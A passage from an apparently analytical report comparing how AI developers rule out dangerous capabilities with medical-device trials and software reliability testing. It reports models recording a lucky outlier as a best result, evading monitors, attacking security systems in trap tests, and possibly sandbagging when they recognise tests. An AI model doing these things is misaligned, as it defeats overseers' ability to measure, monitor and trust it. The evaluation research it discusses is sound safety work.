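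Testing continued for another three and a half weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Those flaws were already public and the model might have seen them in training, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's protective sandbox to run commands on the underlying computer, and turned an ordinary account on the operating system into one with full control.

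On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. One of the two ways to meet it requires working attacks on "many" hardened systems, while the expert examples OpenAI published concern one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to judge whether those examples supported a finding of "many", and it chose the more cautious conclusion.

OpenAI announced on the same day that its safeguards were good enough for release. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitoring provide further protection against the 8.5% it did not refuse. But OpenAI did not state what refusal rate it had required, or how often a harmful request got through all the layers. At first, it limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's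 most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic's tests for automated AI research became too easy for its models. In one, a model has to speed up the code that trains a language model. Anthropic set the cut-off at a fourfold speed-up, which it equated with four to eight hours of skilled human work, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold. By September 2026 Anthropic had stopped running these tests on new models, because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them. A model that exceeds every cut-off may still be far from replacing a research team, but Anthropic can no longer use these tests to show that.

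Anthropic turned to its employees. The table gives the results of two surveys on whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher.

| | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who took part | 16 | 18 |
| Question | Could it replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it? | Can it replace an entry-level researcher or engineer now, or after three months of such improvements? |
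| First answers | 11 "unlikely" (below 50%), 5 something else | 1 thought it already could; 4 gave it a 50% chance after three months |
| After follow-up | 15 below 50%, 1 gave no direct answer | No follow-up |

The February survey was Anthropic's main evidence for ruling out automated research by Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. The survey's lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Fifteen people who each put the chance at 40% would all have ticked it, and it would have looked as if all of them had ruled it out.

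The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic told staff at the start of the survey that it was a main input to the rule-out decision, and the key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in those conversations, though it had only summaries. Anthropic also recorded a "no" for the person who never gave a direct answer, as METR points out in the original version of its review.

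The sample was also small. If 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, up to 17% of their colleagues could still disagree, at 95% confidence. The survey's respondents also worked for the company whose plans depended on the result.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

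For Mythos Preview, Anthropic did not follow up with the staff who gave high answers, which removed one source of bias. The company suspected that the numbers would have fallen if it had. It based the rule-out mainly on its experience of using the model every day, which the Responsible Scaling Officer judged by talking with employees and observing their work. Anthropic concedes that the basis for this judgement is hard to make clear to others.

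In one of its examples, the model finished optimising a piece of code and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded an outlier as its new best result, the kind of mistake a stopping rule should prevent. Such examples are good evidence that the model could not replace a senior researcher, but weaker evidence about how much it could speed up research. As METR notes, AI could speed up research greatly by carrying out all the experiments while people choose the direction.

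The September system card combines Anthropic's experience of using Mythos 5.1 with other measures, but reports no new survey on replacing researchers. One of the measures is a test called CoBench, in which a model gets an old snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and messages and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, which is a rare example of a published number that could count against a future rule-out. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores, apparently from this test, of 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 62.8% for Model 2, a stronger model that Anthropic keeps for internal use.

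### Would a doubling show up in time?

Under Anthropic's current policy, a model can cross the threshold without replacing the researchers if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress and automated research could plausibly account for much of the increase. Anthropic measures the doubling against both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

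Anthropic measures progress by combining many benchmarks into one index and comparing its slope before and after a chosen date. For Mythos Preview, the later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the date, so the rate of progress may already have doubled. Anthropic still judged that the model was below the threshold, mainly because interviews with the people responsible had persuaded it that the gains came from human research. The company calls this its most direct evidence, and the evidence it is least able to support in public.

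The index also can't show a model's effect on research until later models are built. The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects any help that earlier models gave to the people building it, but not Mythos Preview's own effect. It took several more models to tell whether the jump was a one-off or the start of faster progress. By September, Anthropic thought it had been a one-off that raised the whole trend without making later progress faster.

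The delay can be roughly estimated. Mowshowitz treats 1.5 points on the index as about a month of progress, so doubling the pace would add another 1.5 points a month. The 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 extends 3.8 points below its score of about 162. Even if the earlier trend were known perfectly, it would take about two and a half months for the whole interval around a score like this to lie above it. Anthropic would then have to work out the cause.

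Staff can report an effect sooner. In April, Anthropic's technical staff estimated, on average, that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company calculated that overall progress had still less than doubled, because research also needs computing power. By its calculation, a doubling would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. METR suspects that the fourfold figure was too high. Anthropic admits that it would struggle to detect very recent acceleration with its measures. Under the policy, a doubling that Anthropic expects also counts, so the company can act before one is visible, but the forecast again depends on staff judgement.

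### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would in real use. Sandbagging is a particular problem for ruling out a capability, because it could explain a low score, though not a high one such as Astra's.

Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1. For Opus 4.6, it had another Claude model search test transcripts for signs of sandbagging, and staff who checked the suspicious ones found no explicit cases. Such checks work best when a model writes down what it is doing. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among its most capable models at controlling the content of its written reasoning and at completing hidden tasks unnoticed. In the LinuxArena test, Mythos 5.1 evaded a monitoring model in 22% of cases when it answered without extended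 reasoning. Mythos Preview evaded an older, weaker monitor in 15% of cases. Anthropic regards these abilities as weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 may be harder to monitor.

Tests of behaviour are easier to fool, since the model only has to act well when it suspects someone is watching. OpenAI built traps in which a model given very hard hacking tasks could attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement if Astra believed the situations were real, but a model that recognised the traps could produce the same result.

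Suppose a misaligned model, given a chance to misbehave, does so half the time when it thinks the situation is real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 95% of tests, it will misbehave in only 2.5% of them, and it has a 60% chance of passing all of 20 tests.

Mowshowitz disputes a claim in Anthropic's August Risk Report that models' awareness of testing only partly undermines the company's assessments. He thinks it could undermine them quite a bit, and much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. A well-behaved model acts the same way whether or not it notices the test, so an average across ordinary models may make the problem look small, but the assessment has to work for the rare model that would exploit it.

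### How much confidence do the frameworks imply?

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes a broader case against rule-outs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published it in a series that gives its authors' own views. The paper reviews five frameworks from December 2023 to March 2025 and argues that developers treat test results as an upper bound on a model's abilities, when tests give only a lower bound. Developers may also overlook a danger altogether. None of the five frameworks provided for estimating the probability of either mistake or stated how much total risk was acceptable. A developer that proceeds anyway is assuming that any risk it has missed is small.

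Events since then support part of this argument. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model responsible for the breach was not being monitored because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. The ASL-3 and Astra decisions count against another part, because in both the developer allowed for the possibility that its tests had missed something. Anthropic's decision came only two months after the version of its policy that Collman and colleagues criticise.

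These decisions also suggest that a developer acting on suspicion does not need a precise estimate. Let *p* be the probability that a model is above a threshold, *L* the expected loss that safeguards would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. Adding them is worthwhile when *pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*. If the loss is 1,000 times the cost, any probability above 0.1% is enough, so the developer does not need to know whether the probability is 5% or 50%.

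The reply works well when safeguards impose a small burden and the possible harm is very large, which fairly describes adding classifiers to Opus 4. It works less well for a long pause. If the harm would be only five times as great as the burden of pausing, the pause is justified only when the probability of harm exceeds 20%, so it would be justified at 50% but not at 5%. The calculation also shows only that having safeguards is better than having none. Whether a model is safe enough to release with them depends on the residual risk, which still has to be estimated.

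Anthropic has not applied the precautionary rule evenly. Uncertainty about biological weapons led it to treat its models as above the threshold. In April 2026 it was also uncertain about automated research, but it concluded that Mythos Preview was below the threshold, a conclusion it held "with less confidence than for any prior model". Cost may be part of the reason. Anthropic already had classifiers for weapons, while the protections it recommends to the industry for automated research include security against the best-resourced attackers. Collman and colleagues want developers to publish a probability even when it is a guess. If Anthropic had done so in both cases, outsiders could see whether it was less worried about automated research or demanded stronger evidence before acting.

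## Controlled trials with rules fixed in advance

When Anthropic relied on its staff's judgement to rule out automated research, outsiders could not tell whether it chose its standard of evidence before or after seeing the results. Makers of medical devices are also tempted to choose a convenient standard after seeing results. Their regulators expect controlled trials, in which researchers write down how they will judge the outcome, then compare people who receive a device with a similar group who do not. AI developers and independent researchers have begun to run similar trials to measure how much a model helps people with dangerous biological tasks.

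### How the US approves high-risk devices

In the United States, the riskiest medical devices, such as pacemakers and replacement heart valves, need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can be sold. (Most makers of medium-risk devices only have to show that their device is equivalent to one already on the market.) To approve a device, the FDA must find "reasonable assurance" that it is safe and effective. A device counts as safe if its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended, with adequate directions and warnings. It counts as effective if it will give clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is for.

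Neither definition sets a maximum rate of harm, so as written the standard is about as vague as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize". The two standards differ in what counts as evidence and who judges it. A manufacturer can submit any evidence it likes, but under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) the FDA relies only on "valid scientific evidence". According to a 1995 Federal Register notice, the term covers controlled trials but also weaker evidence, such as well-documented case histories by qualified experts and significant experience with a device already on sale. It excludes isolated case reports, reports without enough detail for scientific evaluation, and unsubstantiated opinions. Anthropic's interviews with its own researchers about the causes of faster progress would probably not meet this standard.

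Under the U.S. Code, if a manufacturer asks in writing before it applies, the FDA must meet with it to determine what type of evidence it will need. That decision then binds the agency unless this could be contrary to public health. According to the approval rules reproduced by Lexaris, a manufacturer's omission can count as a false statement, even if unintentional, when it would lead a reasonable person to a particular conclusion about safety.

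### What researchers fix before the data arrive

In a trial's protocol, researchers specify the endpoint (the outcome that will decide the result), the number of participants and the method of analysis. If they aim to show that a device is not much worse than an alternative, they also specify a margin, the largest difference they will accept.

Take an invented trial that compares a new heart valve with an existing one. The endpoint is a serious complication within a year, and researchers expect one in 10% of patients in both groups. They will accept the new valve only if it causes less than 5 percentage points more complications, so the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference must lie below 5 points. If *p* is the complication rate and *d* the margin, each group needs about

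*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 7.84 / 0.05² ≈ 565 patients.

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of success if the valves are equally good. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would quadruple the number of patients needed.

The margin puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. If the manufacturer enrolled only 50 patients per group and found complications in 10% of each, the interval would run from about −12 to +12 points. The valve would fail, even though the two groups had the same complication rate. A researcher who tested only whether the new valve was significantly worse would report "no significant difference" from the same data, and many readers would take that as good news.

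### Acceptable risk under ISO 14971

Trials measure harm, but someone still has to decide how much of it to accept. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, leaves this decision to the manufacturer. The manufacturer's management sets a policy on acceptable risk, and the plan for each device must contain criteria based on that policy, including criteria for risks whose probability can't be estimated. The manufacturer then lists the hazards, estimates the likelihood and severity of the harm from each, and reduces the risks that fail the criteria. If a risk still fails and can't practicably be reduced further, the manufacturer may weigh it against the device's medical benefits. The manufacturer must also judge the residual risk of the device as a whole and check before sale that it has carried out the plan.

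A frontier AI safety framework has the same weakness, since the company chooses its own acceptance criteria. Device manufacturers also choose theirs, but they write them into a plan that outsiders can examine and reject. In the US the FDA reviews these plans for high-risk devices, and in Europe independent organisations called notified bodies do much of the reviewing. The rule about unknown probabilities would also suit AI. OpenAI follows a rule of this kind when it treats a model as above a threshold because it cannot rule that out, but it applies the rule to what the model can do and not to the residual risk.

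### Why early looks need a rule

Researchers often want to look at the results before a trial ends, because patients should not keep receiving a harmful device. But each extra look raises the chance of a false positive. If a device makes no difference and researchers test it once at the 5% level, that chance is 5%. If they take five equally spaced looks, each at the 5% level, and stop at the first significant result, it rises to about 14%. This is less than the 23% for five independent looks because each look includes all the earlier data.

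In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a solution that demands overwhelming results early on and nearly ordinary ones at the end. Let *z* be the observed difference divided by its standard error. At look *k* out of *K*, researchers may stop and declare an effect only if *z* exceeds, in either direction,

*c*√(*K*/*k*),

where *c* keeps the total chance of a false positive at 5%. For five looks, *c* is about 2.04.

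| Look | Share of data collected | *z* needed to stop | Equivalent *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.041 |

A trial with a single look would need a *z* of 1.96, so the final test is only slightly harder than usual. To keep the same chance of detecting a real effect, the trial must plan for up to about 3% more participants. The method protects against false positives only if researchers count every look and don't change the endpoint during the trial.

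Large trials usually give the early results to a data monitoring committee of independent clinicians and statisticians. The committee sees the results for each treatment group, but the manufacturer and the doctors running the trial do not. It can recommend stopping because of harm, because the benefit is already clear, or because the trial is unlikely to answer its question. It treats the stopping boundaries as guidance and also considers side effects and outside evidence. The manufacturer normally makes the final decision and can ignore the advice, but it can't quietly adjust the trial after seeing that the early results look bad.

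An FDA advisory panel works after the trial, once the manufacturer has applied for approval. The Code of Federal Regulations describes the device panels as committees that make recommendations to the FDA's commissioner. The agency decides and can reject the panel's advice. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also only makes recommendations, but to the company that wants to release the model.

### Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4

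A human uplift trial compares people who can use an AI model with people who have only other resources. The uplift is how much better the first group does. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's July comparison of seven developers, lists such a trial only for Anthropic.

For the trial that contributed to its ASL-3 decision, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had basic internet resources, and other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte scored the plans. The control group averaged 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. The uplift with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 was 1.70 times. Every participant made at least one critical error.

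Anthropic had said that the risk would stay acceptable below 2.8 times and that there would be significant additional risk above 5 times. Opus 4's result was below the lower cut-off, which would make the risk acceptable under a literal reading, but Anthropic called the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the danger.

The small size of the groups supports that decision. Anthropic reports the two averages as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13% but gives no interval for their ratio, the uplift. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a rough 95% interval for the uplift runs from 1.7 to 3.7 times. If they are standard errors, the interval is much wider. Either way, the data are compatible with an uplift well above 2.8. A rule requiring the whole interval to lie below 2.8 would have led to the same conclusion without anyone deciding what "close" means.

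No model could have reached the upper cut-off of 5 times, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect score would have been an uplift of only 4 times. Anthropic took the cut-offs from an analysis of real-world risk and admits that a written exercise is a much weaker proxy. It also presents the cut-offs alongside the results, so readers can't check which came first.

### Active Site's laboratory trial

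Someone who can write a good plan may still be unable to carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025 without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on tasks that together represented the process of making a virus. The main endpoint, registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks.

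Four people with AI completed the tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut novices' success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. At the top of the interval, about 17% of novices with AI would complete the tasks.

The researchers took strong precautions against bias. An independent statistician assigned the groups, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group produced them. The team registered its detailed analysis plan after the trial started, but before the analysts learned who was in which group. It also lowered the success threshold for one task after the laboratory work ended, still without knowing the group assignments. Changing a threshold that late is undesirable, but much less serious when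 nobody can tell which group will benefit.

The result depended heavily on the choice of endpoint. On one task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group (*p* = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (*p* = 0.025). A team that chose its endpoint afterwards could have reported that AI significantly helps novices in the laboratory, or that it makes them slightly worse. Because Hong and colleagues had registered their endpoint in advance, they reported no significant difference overall and treated the other results as secondary.

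Their main problem was that so few people succeeded. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial therefore can't show that the models were safe. Hong and colleagues designed it to look for an improvement and set no limit on how much improvement would be acceptable. The result would have shown that uplift was below the limit if the limit had been a tripling, but not if it had been a doubling. Ruling out a doubling would take roughly 460 people in each group, six times as many as Active Site had. This assumes that AI really makes no difference, that 6.6% of novices succeed and that the researchers want an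 80% chance of a clear answer.

Developers have not agreed on a margin either. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) notes that companies' thresholds all refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift without defining it. Companies also measure uplift from different starting points. Anthropic compares its models with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI with the tools of 2021, and Amazon with whatever is publicly available now. With a moving baseline like Amazon's, each new model could add little to the one before while the total help available to an attacker kept growing.

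### Newer trials

Novices gain much more from AI on computer-based tasks than in laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87, where 1 means no effect), with accuracy rising from about 5% to over 17%. The contrast with Active Site's result suggests that computer-based tests can greatly overstate what novices could do in a laboratory, at least with 2025 models.

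In April 2026 Anthropic reported two trials with PhD-level biologists. In the first, participants had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol, and graders checked it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Twelve people using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, and ten using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable, a cut-off based on the quality of the protocols rather than how much the model improved them. The Mythos Preview group missed the cut-off but did significantly better than six people with only the internet, so the trial still found uplift.

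In the second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Anthropic would have counted even one plan as notable if graders found it credible, greatly improved by the model and distinguishable from the work of earlier models. No plan qualified. The threshold was suitably sensitive, but with no successes among ten participants, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

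*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial that Amazon ran. Its 527 participants, who had limited technical training, wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group worked without the model, another used it from the start, and a third wrote a plan without it and then used it to revise the plan. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them.

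Amazon defined material uplift before it saw the results. On at least one measure, the improvement had to be statistically significant at the 5% level, after correction for multiple comparisons, and equal to at least 10% of the scale. Both new and revised plans had to meet these conditions. Only the radiological plans met them. Amazon changed the model's training and its filters, tested again and found that the model no longer exceeded the limits. Of these trials, this one comes closest to the practice for medical devices, because an unfavorable result had a definite consequence before release.

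But Amazon's rule treats a result that is not significant as no material uplift, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. If two independent comparisons each had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, both would detect it only 64% of the time. The correction for many comparisons makes a miss more likely still. It guards against false positives, the main worry when a manufacturer claims a benefit, but in a safety test overlooking a danger is the worse mistake. A smaller trial would also be more likely to clear the model, whereas the heart valve with only 50 patients per group failed. Amazon could fix this by keeping its 10% margin and requiring the whole confidence interval to lie below it.

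### How long a result lasts

Active Site's participants used models that are now well out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and handled poorly written questions less well than 2026 models do. They conclude that new trials could find more uplift. Participants may not have got the most from the old models either, since 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image to it.

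Anthropic has released a series of stronger models since its trial of Opus 4, most recently Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In the system card for Mythos 5, an earlier model in this series, Anthropic had already written that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. A null result from 2025 is therefore weak evidence about what people can do with AI at the end of 2026. Active Site's finding that about 7% of novices succeeded with only the internet should remain useful for longer, because researchers had previously disagreed about this baseline.

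### What AI developers could adopt

Pre-registration would be the easiest practice to copy. Before a trial, a developer could deposit with an outside body a dated plan stating the endpoint, sample size, cut-off and analysis. If the details were dangerous, the outside body could keep them secret and confirm only that the developer had followed the plan. This would have established when Anthropic chose its figure of 2.8, and it need not have delayed Opus 4.

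A margin is harder to set because it has to connect performance in a trial with risk in the world. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* provides one estimate of that connection. Forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the Active Site trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. On that estimate, anyone who considers a doubling intolerable would want a margin well below five. However, respondents to the survey that accompanied the trial had predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, far above the actual rates, so a developer should not rely heavily on such forecasts.

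A monitoring committee could help with a trial that runs for several weeks while the developer prepares a release, though it would add little to a two-day writing exercise. If strong uplift appeared early, the committee could warn the developer to add safeguards before the trial ended. A developer hoping for a null result also has a reason to stop early, because almost any trial will show no significant difference when it has collected little data. The committee should therefore be able to raise an alarm at any planned interim analysis but clear the model only when the trial is complete.

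A serious objection to controlled trials is that they are slow. According to a co-author of the Active Site trial, writing for METR (2026), developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The co-author proposes large trials perhaps twice a year, each covering several models, to check whether the quicker tests used for individual releases are reliable. This could work for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can tighten the safeguards if a later trial shows more risk than expected, but not for a model whose weights anyone can download. US medical device law similarly requires the FDA to consider whether controls after sale can reduce the effectiveness data it needs beforehand.

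Cost is a weaker objection. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which a frontier developer could easily afford. Most of that cost was fixed, so adding another model would be fairly cheap. According to the METR post, the main shortage is skilled staff, since setting up the trial took four people more than a year.

Rare catastrophes are the hardest problem for any trial. Researchers measure how much a model helps a typical participant, but the danger may come from one unusually capable or persistent attacker. If one novice in 10,000 could succeed with AI, a trial would need about 30,000 participants for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Device trials also miss rare faults, but a manufacturer can recall a device after the first injuries, while an attacker who succeeds once with a biological weapon could kill thousands of people. Even a large trial with a well-chosen margin can't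 rule out such an attacker, so the developer also needs evidence that its safeguards would stop them.

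## Failure counts and development process in software

Controlled trials involve tens or hundreds of people, but a safeguard on a popular AI model may face millions of requests. Testers can send it many thousands of harmful requests and count how many get through. Engineers have long used failure counts to judge software that shuts down nuclear reactors or flies aircraft. They know how many failure-free tests are needed to support a given claim, and that the most critical software would need more tests than anyone could run.

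### How many passes are enough

Let *p* be the probability that a system fails a single test. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with confidence *C* that the failure probability is below *p*, testers need a run so long that a system at *p* would have had at most a 1 − *C* chance of completing it. The smallest such number is

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

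| Claim: fails less than | Passes needed at 95% confidence | Passes needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 time in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 time in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

The formula gives a stopping rule that anyone can check. Testing ends when the system has passed *n* tests or failed one. But the formula works only if the tests are independent, they match the situations the system will meet in use, in the same proportions, and testers notice every failure.

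A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system can come close to meeting these conditions. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe one whose software needed a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 demands. The plan was to run 5,000 realistic emergencies on the owner's simulator without a failure, slightly more than the 4,603 in the table. The target could be this modest because the reactor had other defences, including a simple backup system that did not use software. The regulator still based the licence on qualitative arguments, and the owner offered the test as an extra.

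### Why nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours

Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight-hours. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit, a test would have to run for about 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 34 years, which is still far too long for a new aircraft.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. They then examined ways to avoid such long tests.

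One approach is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

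Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second. Two or more versions will fail together about once in 100 million hours if they fail independently, but about once in 280 hours if they always fail on the same inputs. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Engineers can't assume that shared failures are rare, and measuring them would take as long as testing the whole system.

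Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with what an assessor believed beforehand. If the assessor starts with no view about the failure rate and the software runs for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will survive another *t* hours is

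*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

On its own, a thousand hours without a failure gives only even odds of another thousand. Even odds of a billion hours without a failure would require a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. An assessor who wants a stronger conclusion from a short test must already have good reasons to trust the software. Littlewood and Strigini looked for such reasons in similar products, good development methods and mathematical proofs, and found that even together these sources fell well short of what the most critical systems need.

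Faster computers have since made much longer simulated tests possible. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment works and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also deny having set a universal limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

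Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by relying less on the software. The 1993 paper cites British nuclear guidelines under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further protection the plant needed had to come from something other than the software.

### What to require after a failed test

Suppose the reactor software fails on the 1,000th demand and engineers fix the fault. A cautious regulator might treat the repaired software as new and require the full test again. Littlewood and Wright show that this can be too lenient, even though the software gets no credit for the 999 demands it passed. The regulator would also be ignoring the failure, which is evidence that the software may have other faults. If developers can retry as often as they like, even bad software will eventually pass.

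Littlewood and Wright's alternative counts every demand and every failure since testing began. It assumes that the fix did not improve reliability, because the fault removed may have rarely caused failures. One version requires 99% confidence that the software fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The other requires a 99% probability that it will handle the next 46 demands without failing. Both start with 4,602 demands, one fewer than the formula gives, because the Bayesian and standard methods differ slightly.

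| First failure occurs on demand | Further passes needed: failure-rate version | Further passes needed: next-46 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

The failure-rate version gives software that fails late an easier second test, while the next-46 version always makes the second test harder than the first. Littlewood and Wright prefer the next-46 version for critical systems, partly because operators care whether the system will work over a given period.

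Neither version accounts for the possibility that a repair makes the software worse. This is a serious gap for AI, because retraining a model to fix one behaviour can change many others. These numbers do not apply to Amazon's retest of its model after the radiological result, because that retest measured uplift. The principle that a retest after a failure should be harder to pass than the original test still applies.

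A confidence level also does not rule out very bad outcomes. If an assessor is 99% confident that software fails less than once in 1,000 demands, the remaining 1% could be the chance that it always fails. In that worst case, the chance of failure on the next demand is about 1.1% (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001), eleven times the rate in the claim. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that assessors can rarely be certain of a safety claim, so expert judgement will continue to matter.

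Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to limit how much that judgement has to supply. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains, assessors state only the beliefs they can justify, and then use the least favourable starting assumptions consistent with them. Suppose an assessor can justify only one belief before testing, a probability *θ* that the software fails at most once in 10,000 demands. In the worst case, if the software is not that good, its failure rate is just over 1 in 1,000. After 3,000 passes, the assessor's confidence that the rate is no more than 1 in 1,000 is at least

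*θ* × 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ / [*θ* × 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ + (1 − *θ*) × 0.999³⁰⁰⁰].

The result is 99.3% if *θ* was 90%, 94% if it was 50%, and only 62% if it was 10%. The first formula would give 95% confidence in all three cases, but this calculation shows that a sceptic with a low *θ* has a legitimate reason to ask for more tests. It makes the assumption about *θ* explicit, though someone still has to justify it.

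Later work has relaxed other assumptions. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that assessors don't have to assume tests are independent. This would be useful in AI, where testers often generate thousands of prompts from a few templates. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), the cautious result gets closer to the ordinary Bayesian one as assessors justify more of their starting beliefs.

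### Failure counts for AI safeguards

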